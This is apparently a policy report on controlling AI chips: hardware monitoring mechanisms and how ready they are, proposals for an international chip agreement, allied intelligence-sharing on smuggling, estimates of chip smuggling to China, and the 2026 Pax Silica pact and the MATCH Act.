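Ansari cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term, but thinks a version built into the hardware with strong protection against tampering needs more research.

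### What is ready and what is not

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, from those that governments could use now to those that nobody knows how to build. Some have versions at different stages. These are examples:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspecting data centres, monitoring their power use, checking cloud companies' billing records, analysing trade data |
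| Needs engineering but no basic research | Timing checks in software, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Reliable counting of a chip's calculations, proof of how a company trained a model, built-in off switches |
| Speculative | Training that can start only when several governments approve it cryptographically |

Most of the checks that are ready to use involve people or existing records. The H100 has counters that track its calculations, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and software can access them. At the time of the study, the chip's secure area could confirm what a single chip was running, but not a job spread over thousands of chips, which is how companies train large models. Software can identify AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but the tests behind that figure did not include operators who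 were trying to hide their activity.

The owner of a chip can also take it apart. Ansari thinks that existing protections, properly enforced, could stop most companies that want to avoid a licence. A government laboratory could defeat these protections, but it would have to work on each chip separately, which is hardly practical for thousands of chips. He argues that hardware should aim to leave evidence of tampering but does not need to prevent it completely.

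The ratings come from one author's reading of published work. He did not survey other experts or test any hardware, and chipmakers may have made unannounced progress. When his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for the new chips to replace enough of the old ones.

Governments that depend on American chips may not want Washington to be able to turn those chips off, and engineering cannot solve that political problem. Recent experience with AI models gives them a reason for concern. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so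 it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Chips already in those countries were not affected, but remote off switches could have allowed Washington to disable them too.

### Chips in exchange for safety commitments

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to regulate advanced AI safely. An International AI Agency would set the standard for safe regulation and check which countries met it. Belfield borrows the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may export nuclear material only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

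He suggests building the agreement in four phases:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Companies keep a record of who is responsible for each chip. If one disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it. Auditors visit randomly chosen suppliers and data centres.
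3. Members require security features in the chips, such as location checks or a remote off switch.
4. Members refuse advanced chips to countries that stay outside the safety regime.

He writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to reply to a location check. The difference would actually be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method more practical than he suggests.

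The plan depends on a few countries controlling the supply. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. This was still a fair description in 2026, but Ansari estimates that these countries' advantage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. The hardware for phase 3 would arrive between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest if it takes as long as he expects.

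Belfield also assumes that countries cannot get far by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. A country with only older chips would not lead in AI, but those chips may be enough to do harm. A country can also download a model that someone else has trained. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government institutes in which Kimi K3 broke through an entire simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models did so in six or seven. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so refusing a country large shipments would not deny it this capability.

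The suppliers would also have to turn away customers. Belfield expects them to do so because they would not want unregulated competitors to undercut their own companies. That may be true of a small "compute haven", his term for a country that attracts AI companies by not regulating them, but it is less convincing for a large market. The Netherlands and Japan shared many of the United States' worries about China but still disagreed with it about which machines to withhold.

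Belfield would create the agency from the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and he thinks the whole project could take years or decades. In his view, the most likely result is an agency of American allies without China. That would make his agreement more like CoCom than the treaty he models it on, though China could in principle gain access by accepting verification. He concedes that others may see the agreement as unfair, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. But they would know what standard they had to meet, and an agency that included their representatives would be harder to dismiss as an American tool.

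### Who writes the standard and who checks it

| | Who writes the standard | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved data centres | The US government | US officials, using the operator's reports |
| Diffusion rule, 18 allies | The US government | Mostly the buyer, by certifying itself |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency | The agency, with audits of the chip registry |

Trade is quick when buyers check their own compliance, but a dishonest company can lie, as Toshiba Machine did to Japanese officials in the 1980s. American checks are more demanding and do not require governments to negotiate a standard. However, the US government can reverse its policy, as it did four months after publishing the diffusion rule. Allies had no say in that decision, even if they had spent those months preparing data centres for approval.

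A joint body would give allies a say, but it would have to persuade them that the hardware had no hidden weaknesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for a British government research funder, describes how it might do this. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a security processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules. Governments could review an existing design together or develop a new one, justifying every choice to each other. Two groups of countries that did not trust each other could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Using two security processors instead of one might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, by the report's illustrative figures. Allies could probably rely on joint review and use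 only one.

Inspectors from the body would then watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If they recognise every compromised device they sample, the chance of catching a batch of *n* compromised devices is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance is less than 10 per cent for a batch of 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. Inspectors would probably catch someone who wanted to build a secret data centre, because that would require thousands of compromised devices. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal an AI model.

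## Why allies struggle to share intelligence on chip smuggling and theft

Inspections and location checks may show that a chip or machine has gone to the wrong place, but the government that finds this out often has no power over the seller or the port. It has to warn another government, and several things can stop the warning from getting through.

Suppose an American intelligence agency intercepts a message about a Japanese dry-etching machine. A Malaysian trading company has ordered it, but the message suggests that the real customer is a Chinese chipmaker on the US Entity List. The sale needs a licence from an official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in Tokyo. If METI has already approved it, a customs officer in Yokohama could still hold the crate. The warning is useful only if it reaches one of these two officials before the ship sails.

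### Getting the warning out of Washington

The agency may not be looking for such messages. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by a Washington think tank, recommended making export control enforcement a top priority for intelligence collection, so presumably it was not one at the time. It also recommended that intelligence and Commerce Department analysts work in a joint team.

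If the agency does have the message, it will probably classify it, because a reader could work out whose communications the agency can intercept. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, requires certain federal officials to share information that would help enforce export controls, but only as far as this is consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods. The agency may therefore have lawful grounds for withholding the message from BIS, let alone Japan.

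If a British agency intercepted the message and gave it to the United States, the United States would have to ask Britain before telling Japan. Under the principle of originator control, a state that receives intelligence may not pass it on or use it without the consent of the state that supplied it.

Agencies often get round these problems by writing a shorter version that leaves out the source. METI might then receive a note advising it to look closely at the Malaysian company. This is safer to send, but the official who reads it cannot tell whether it rests on an intercepted message or a rumour. Japanese officials had a similar problem in the Toshiba case, when they had little means of deciding between an allegation and a denial.

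Perhaps the same Malaysian company tried to buy an American etching machine last year and BIS refused the licence. METI would want to know this, but it might not find out from Wassenaar's reports of refused licences, which include the buyer's name only for the more sensitive items.

The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to withhold from the public licence applications, its decisions on them and the evidence from its investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing the information is in the national interest. The confidentiality clause does not address sharing with foreign governments. A confidential message to METI would be hard to call public disclosure, and the clause also protects information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", so Congress evidently expected some information to go abroad.

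The clause probably allows BIS to send the message but doesn't require it to. American enforcement agencies, by contrast, must give each other the licensing information they need. An official takes a risk by sending a company's file to Tokyo and can avoid that risk by doing nothing.

Allies also worry that Congress could disclose what they tell BIS. The clause keeps their information from the public too, but the congressional committees that deal with export controls can ask for anything BIS has obtained under the Act. A full committee can then disclose even confidential material if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

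### What Japanese law lets METI do with it

When an ally warns Tokyo about chip smuggling or theft, someone there must be allowed to read the warning. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024) explains that Japan's older secrecy law covered only highly sensitive government information, not the less sensitive grade known as "confidential". An American agency could not count on that law to protect a confidential tip about a chip factory.

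A new Japanese law has filled this gap since 16 May 2025. It covers economic subjects such as critical infrastructure and advanced semiconductors, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*. The law, published in English by Japanese Law Translation as the *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), lets a ministry classify information for five years at a time, normally for no more than 30 years in total.

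In Japan, only ministers, some other senior office-holders and people with a security clearance may handle critical economic security information. With a candidate's consent, the government checks their criminal record, past handling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health, finances and the nationality of close relatives. A clearance lasts up to ten years. Anyone who leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information*. Critics consider the background checks an invasion of privacy.

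The American clause and the Japanese law treat possible recipients differently.

| Who wants the information | US licence and investigation records | Japan's classified economic security information |
|---|---|---|
| Other agencies at home | Enforcement agencies must exchange what they need, subject to protecting sources | Ministries may share it for national security work, if the ministry that classified it consents |
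| A foreign government | The clause does not mention this | Allowed for national security work, if that government gives it equivalent protection |
| A company | The clause does not mention this | Only an approved contractor, under a contract |
| Criminal investigators | Covered by the duty to exchange information | Allowed if this poses no significant risk to national security |
| The legislature | Committees can ask for it | Allowed for closed inquiries, on the same condition |

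METI can therefore receive the warning about the etching machine and give it to a licensing official with a clearance. If the official handling the application has no clearance, a cleared superior could tell them to hold it. The customs officer in Yokohama needs only a container number and an instruction to open the container. Informing the toolmaker is harder. METI cannot show the company the classified details unless it is an approved contractor, so METI may have to refuse the licence without telling the company everything METI knows.

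The new law might not cover this warning. Its definition concerns threats to essential services and to the supply chains of products that Japan depends on. A plot to steal a Japanese manufacturing process fits that definition fairly well, but a Malaysian company's plan to resell one machine to China fits less well, because the danger lies in what China might make with the machine.

### Turning a tip into evidence

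METI can refuse a licence on suspicion, but a prosecutor has to prove that someone broke the law. If the machine has already been exported, Japanese investigators may be able to see the American message, but they will find it hard to use in court because the defendant will want to know its source.

Investigators usually have to treat the message as a lead and look for invoices, shipping papers or emails that support it. Some of these will be in Malaysia, and getting them in a form a court will accept may take a formal request between governments, known as mutual legal assistance. A US Justice Department official praised the record of the United States, Japan and South Korea on such requests and extradition, according to Legal Newsline's *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Bruce Swartz Addresses Disruptive Technology Protection Network* (2024). Cooperation among those three does not help much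 when the papers are in a fourth country such as Malaysia.

### Reasons to say nothing

An agency may be right to stay silent. If the Malaysian order collapses a few days after the buyers discussed it by phone, they may guess that someone was listening and change how they communicate. The agency would then have stopped one machine but lost its warning of later ones. Stopping a few dozen chips does not justify that loss, but stopping a machine that the Chinese factory could not replace may. The agency that controls the source usually makes this judgement, although METI may know more about how much the machine matters.

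Officials also fear that shared data will help a competitor. A licence application shows the customer and exactly what it wants to buy. If BIS tells METI that it stopped an American toolmaker from supplying the Malaysian company, METI learns of a customer with an unfilled order. METI both promotes Japanese industry and licenses its exports, and the US Commerce Department does the same for American industry. American refusals have sent business to allies before, as when a Chinese institute that could not buy from Emcore bought from Aixtron in Germany.

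Governments could protect most of an exporter's secrets by sharing only the buyer's name and the type of machine, but the name is probably the most useful information in the file to a rival's sales department.

### Channels built since 2023

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have shared intelligence for decades as the "Five Eyes". Their export control enforcers held their first forum in Ottawa in June 2023, according to the Canada Border Services Agency's *CBSA hosts the first Five Eyes Export Enforcement Forum in Ottawa* (2023). They agreed to exchange information about violations and smuggling trends, and hoped this would lead to joint investigations and coordinated penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023).

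These five governments already trust each other with classified material, so Washington could probably share a warning more easily with London than with Tokyo. But the group has concentrated on Russia. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Joint Statement on the Second Annual Export Enforcement Five Conference* (2024), the members report that they exchange intelligence, tell each other about additions to their blacklists and have seized goods that Russia was trying to buy. They do not give the number of seizures or mention China or AI chips.

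The Disruptive Technology Protection Network has more relevant members: the United States, Japan and South Korea. It grew out of their leaders' meeting at Camp David in August 2023 and held its first summit in Washington in April 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Departments Of Justice And Commerce Launch The Disruptive Technology Protection Network* (2024) lists the agencies that took part, including the licensing and customs authorities of all three countries, American and South Korean justice officials, and the Japanese police. The METI official and the customs officer in the etching machine example both work for agencies that attended.

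At the summit, officials compared recent cases and signed two memoranda of intent. METI's *Japan-U.S.-ROK Export Control Enforcement Meeting Held* (2024) reports an agreement to share information and cooperate more closely. Neither government's announcement mentions new legal powers, so each agency presumably still follows its own secrecy rules. Japan's clearance law would not take effect for more than a year.

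In November 2024, South Korean officials discussed new initiatives within the network and planned a joint team to speed up investigations of important leaks, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea launches joint task force to stop tech leaks and secure innovation* (2024). It is unclear how active the network has been since then. A separate secretariat that coordinates wider cooperation among Japan, the United States and South Korea was still meeting in August 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S.-ROK Trilateral Coordinating Secretariat Meeting* (2026).

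Neither group includes Taiwan or the Netherlands, which have some of the technology most worth stealing, or Singapore or Malaysia, which feature in several of the alleged smuggling cases.

The EU has a narrower channel for sharing information, since its members must consult each other before approving a sale that one of them has refused. Rogowsky thinks the G7 should replace its reactive, ad hoc coordination with a "Tech Control Alliance" that would share licence data as well as control lists. METI could then find out about the refused Malaysian buyer. But South Korea and Taiwan are not in the G7, and G7 members would still have to overcome their fear of helping each other's companies.

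The United States also has Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with several countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, these require the partner to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. They give Washington a stronger claim to a partner's help than a memorandum of intent does. But as BIS describes them, the duties fall on the partner, and it is not clear that a partner could use the agreements to get information from BIS.

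### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

The best-documented recent theft of chip know-how involved companies from two friendly countries, Japan and Taiwan. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, wanted to supply more machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, asked former colleagues for confidential information that would help it do so.

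Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly got information from two engineers who still worked at TSMC. They photographed material, including secrets about the etching equipment for the 2-nanometre process, so that Tokyo Electron could assess and improve its own machines. TSMC found irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors had detained Chen and the two engineers by the end of the month.

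In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. An employee of the Tokyo Electron unit, whom prosecutors had accused of destroying evidence, received a suspended sentence. The court also fined the unit NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). Taipei Times (2026) reports that the court suspended the fine for three years on the condition that the unit pay the same total, with NT$100 million going to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. In July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

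The case moved quickly because the victim, suspects and evidence were all in Taiwan. TSMC could give prosecutors its own records, which they could use in court without exposing an intelligence source. But the leak had gone on for well over a year before TSMC reported it.

It was harder to establish whether the secrets had left Taiwan. Tokyo Electron also supplies Samsung and Intel (Fortune, 2025), so what it learned from TSMC might be valuable to TSMC's competitors. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the information had reached third parties. To check this independently, Taiwanese prosecutors would probably have needed Japan's help to examine one of its most important technology companies. Investigators did find other TSMC secrets, including know-how for chips below 14 nanometres, in the Taiwanese unit's cloud storage.

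### AI chips that passed through partner countries

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest chip smuggling case ever. The servers allegedly went through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. None of the three had been convicted when BIS described the case.

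*Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip smuggling study from the research group Epoch AI, notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to one of the intermediaries long before the indictment. Investigators had good reason to keep quiet, since publicity might have led suspects to destroy evidence. But a customs officer in Southeast Asia who relied on public information would not have known that BIS was worried about this intermediary.

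Another case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that the processors went to China. To find out, investigators would need to compare Nvidia's sales records, Singaporean company records and the contents of buildings in Malaysia, and no single government has direct access to all three.

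In a different case, Singapore used its own law to charge three people with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million, which the authorities suspected them of diverting. The charges depend on whether someone lied to a supplier, so Singapore could prosecute without enforcing American export controls and could use evidence from companies in its jurisdiction.

### How many chips reach China

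Prosecutors and journalists uncovered the known cases, and nobody knows how much they missed. Epoch AI tried to estimate the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways, then combined the results. It measured computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| Method | Starting point | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Chips that were allegedly diverted or went missing outside China | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
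| Resale | Number of sellers in China, multiplied by chips per seller | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | A blend that gives more weight to diversion | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The diversion method starts with public allegations, which total almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of that total. Epoch AI reduces the figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

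This last step matters most. If 240,000 of the alleged chips really reached China and the known cases are 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is 300,000. If they are 10 per cent, it is 2.4 million. Epoch AI's best guess is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. (The main text puts the upper end of the range at 80 per cent, but a footnote puts it at 60.)

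Epoch AI's resale method used press reports on Chinese dealers, who can be fairly open because selling the chips is not illegal in China. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and a wider range in 2025, then added an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer.

The two methods give similar results, but some cases appear in both. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging the two results narrows the combined range.

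CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes, one through small resellers and one through cloud companies that act as fronts, using figures from known cases where it could. Its analysts also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the analysts thought these claims were probably unreliable.

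An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025 and got 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI also borrowed part of CNAS's method, so this estimate does not independently support Epoch AI's figure.

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Governments could probably narrow the ranges by pooling their records of refused licences, seizures and failed inspections. For now, officials cannot tell from the published estimates whether smuggling is a minor source of China's AI chips or the main one.

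### Who is available to act on a warning

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers of all the kinds of products it controls, in 73 countries, or about 25 per country. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out most of them. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, although it handled about 30,500 applications in the 2025 calendar year. The rest took place after delivery, when it is too late to stop the removal of any machine that an inspector finds missing.

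BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, including roughly $55 million for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026, and BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff this year. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases, such as the $95 million settlement with the design software company Cadence, can account for much of such an increase.

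More investigators may not make it easier for allies to get an answer from BIS. CSIS wrote in spring 2026 that BIS had sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, on top of the limits on travel to Wassenaar meetings. Many employees had left, including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements on chip equipment. BIS's annual report describes active talks with partners about chipmaking equipment, but senior officials can hold such talks while their staff remain restricted. It is unclear whether the limits were still in force at the end of 2026. If they were, a METI official with doubts about a Malaysian buyer might have had trouble finding anyone at BIS who was allowed to discuss them.

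## Pax Silica and the MATCH Act, December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a voluntary pact with friendly countries on the supply chain for AI. Less than four months later, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give some of the same countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own law to their companies. As of 9 December 2026, the bill was close to a final vote.

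### A pact without a licensing procedure

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a joint declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign. Taiwan, Canada and the European Union took part as guests. Later signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (January 2026), India (February) and the Netherlands (June).

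The declaration covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Signatories promise to rely less on a few dominant suppliers, invest together and protect sensitive technology, but these promises are political and have no legal force. The declaration has no control list, so a company sending an etching machine or an AI chip to another signatory needs the same export licence as before. It also has no procedure for warning other signatories about a refused buyer or a suspected smuggler, so a Japanese official with doubts about a Malaysian trading company would still have to use the channels governments have built since 2023.

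Signing Pax Silica does not change how BIS treats a country. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, but BIS added the country to its group of close partners only in July, through a separate rule.

Governments could join Pax Silica easily because they gave up little. The Netherlands signed in the same month that its trade minister went to Washington to argue against the MATCH Act. It could do both because the declaration did not oblige it to refuse any sale to China. Pax Silica may help governments plan mines and factories together. But several members make little or no chipmaking equipment, so it would be an awkward forum for negotiating controls on that equipment.

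### The machines and factories in the bill

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill. The House version has two main controls, one on machines and one on factories.

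The first would stop certain machines from going to almost any buyer in China. It covers equipment and components that no "country of concern" makes in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The original bill also required officials to include several types of machine, among them all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That would include ASML's older, less accurate models, which the EU's common list probably leaves out.

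The second control would block the sale of nearly all equipment and parts subject to American law to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. The sponsors wanted to stop the equipment makers from using allied parts to build replacements for allied machines.

Both controls exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, but would not exempt a new factory, even if the same company built it.

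Servicing matters as much as sales, because Chinese factories already own many of the machines. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. Under the bill, an ASML engineer in Veldhoven who explained over the phone how to adjust a machine in Shanghai would be servicing it. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands currently has a general restriction on such help.

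### From the first review to American controls

Baumgartner later offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under its terms, the process would go like this:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, US officials consult allies and identify the key machines and Chinese factories.
2. From the first day, they also ask every "allied supplier country" to adopt the controls. This means any country that makes the key equipment and is not a country of concern. Because the definition of equipment includes components, Germany could count as well as Japan and the Netherlands.
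3. Within 120 days they report to Congress on which allies have acted and what further incentives the others might need.
4. Within 240 days they either certify that all allied suppliers have put the controls into effect, or send Congress a list of those that have not.
5. The Secretary of Commerce can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls.
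6. If officials cannot give the certificate, the Secretary has to impose American controls on equipment from the countries on the list.

If such a law took effect on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 29 August, or until 28 October with the extension. That is probably enough time for a new national rule, since the Dutch government published its regulation on immersion machines in 2023 about three months after announcing it. But the same control took 29 months to reach the EU's common list, so the Netherlands could hardly meet the deadline through the EU, which it had looked to for protection against Chinese retaliation.

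By the same 240-day deadline, the Secretary would also have to tighten American controls to cover all the key equipment made in the United States. American toolmakers would therefore lose some Chinese sales too.

### The same practical effect

Under the MATCH Act, an ally could adopt controls that differ from the American rules, provided it chose controls "having the same practical effect". American officials would also have to look at which licences the ally grants. BIS uses a different test for its licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, comparing the technical wording of control lists.

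That creates a problem for the Netherlands. Dutch law already requires a licence for many of these machines, and the government could add more without naming China. A rule that covered every destination could still pass the test if Dutch officials refused nearly all Chinese applications. But the Dutch trade minister reads EU law as barring them from promising those refusals in advance.

The United States would continue to supervise an ally's controls after the ally had passed. If American officials decided that a country had "materially weakened" its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The revised versions of the bill count changes in licensing practice, as well as changes in the law, as weakening. A series of Dutch license approvals could therefore bring American controls back even if the Dutch regulation stayed the same.

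Under the bill, the United States alone would decide whether an ally's rules were good enough. It gives allies no way to challenge that decision, although the June version has officials consult them on which machines and factories to cover. CoCom members, by contrast, assessed their own systems against standards they had agreed on together.

### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The bill would extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that are the product of American technology, have any controlled American content, or contain a chip presumed to come from American tools or software. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip. BIS's equipment rule of December 2024 had a similar reach, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The revised versions of the bill list removing such exemptions among the methods the Secretary could use.

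The Secretary could also act through suppliers. Some parts in ASML's machines come from the United States, and the Secretary could forbid their use in machines bound for China. A foreign company would find this hard to evade, because the American supplier could stop deliveries.

When the controls took effect, BIS would write to the heads of toolmakers in allied countries to explain their duties and the penalties for breaking American law. ASML could then hold a Dutch licence to export a machine that American law barred it from selling.

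The bill's export controls apply to the allies on the list, but the clause requiring a licence for servicing does not mention the list. Under a literal reading, if the Netherlands failed the test and Japan passed, Japanese engineers might still need American permission to repair a machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Officials could lift controls for an ally that had complied, which would probably avoid this outcome, but the bill does not require them to.

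The whole law would expire after five years.

### How the terms changed

In April, Baumgartner proposed replacing his entire original text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave allies more time and made several controls less rigid. He made further changes in June.

| | Original bill, 2 April | Replacement, late April | Defence bill amendment, 16 June |
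|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Policy on licences for the key machines | Refuse | Presume refusal | Presume refusal |
| Allies' part in the first review | None | None | US officials consult them |
| Certificates sent to Congress in confidence | No provision | No provision | Allowed |

A presumption of refusal allows occasional approvals, unlike a flat policy of refusal. The April replacement also referred to entries on the US control list instead of naming types of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that this removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. The bill still covers immersion lithography. The new wording refers to the US list's entry for the less accurate machines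 and appears to set aside its limit on overlay, so ASML's older models would still fall under the bill.

The list of factories shrank more. The original bill covered any current or former factory of Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or several other Chinese companies. It also covered the factories of any company that had a joint venture or research agreement with one of them, without requiring those factories to be in China. Taken literally, a European chipmaker with a research agreement with Huawei could have lost access to equipment for its factories at home. The replacement dropped the clause about partners and no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, although their factories would still be covered if they made advanced chips in China.

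The June confidentiality provision could make it easier for allies to cooperate. Dutch and Japanese officials have sometimes restricted sales quietly to avoid Chinese retaliation, and American officials could now accept such measures without publishing their certificate. But the provision does not mention the list of allies that have failed to cooperate, so a government's refusal might still be made public.

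### The case for a deadline

The sponsors argue that controls fail if a Chinese factory can replace an American machine with a Japanese or Dutch one. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, says the bill will "close loopholes" and let American and allied toolmakers compete on equal terms. The House Select Committee's sales data give the sponsors' argument some support, but they also show that American companies sold heavily to Chinese buyers that Washington had not yet listed.

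A deadline also addresses the complaint that earlier diplomacy was too slow. The United States first restricted equipment for advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, and four years later it was still negotiating with its allies about servicing such equipment. An allied government that expects no penalty for delaying has good reason to delay, especially while its companies are earning money in China.

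The MATCH Act is stricter than its sponsors' description of it. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes American controls as a last resort if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" within 150 days. Under the bill, progress only qualifies an ally for an extension, and the ally must have its own controls in force to avoid American ones.

The bill protects American companies more explicitly than allied ones. Under the revised versions, the Secretary may not grant the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. ASML and Tokyo Electron receive no equivalent protection. The texts also state that they do not direct officials to impose controls on American companies that allies do not match. This fits the aim of a level playing field but makes it easier for critics abroad to see the bill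 as industrial policy.

### The Dutch campaign against it

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what ASML may sell to China. In November 2026 it called the MATCH Act's reach over those sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as one of the government's strongest warnings yet to Washington, backed by parliament.

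In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He promised to do whatever it took to persuade the Americans and to look for a common solution, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

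Outsiders cannot easily judge Jetten's point about existing agreements because the governments never published the terms of their 2023 deal. If the Netherlands has complied with the deal, the bill would punish a partner that cooperated. If the terms left out older machines and servicing, the Dutch could have complied fully and still failed the new test.

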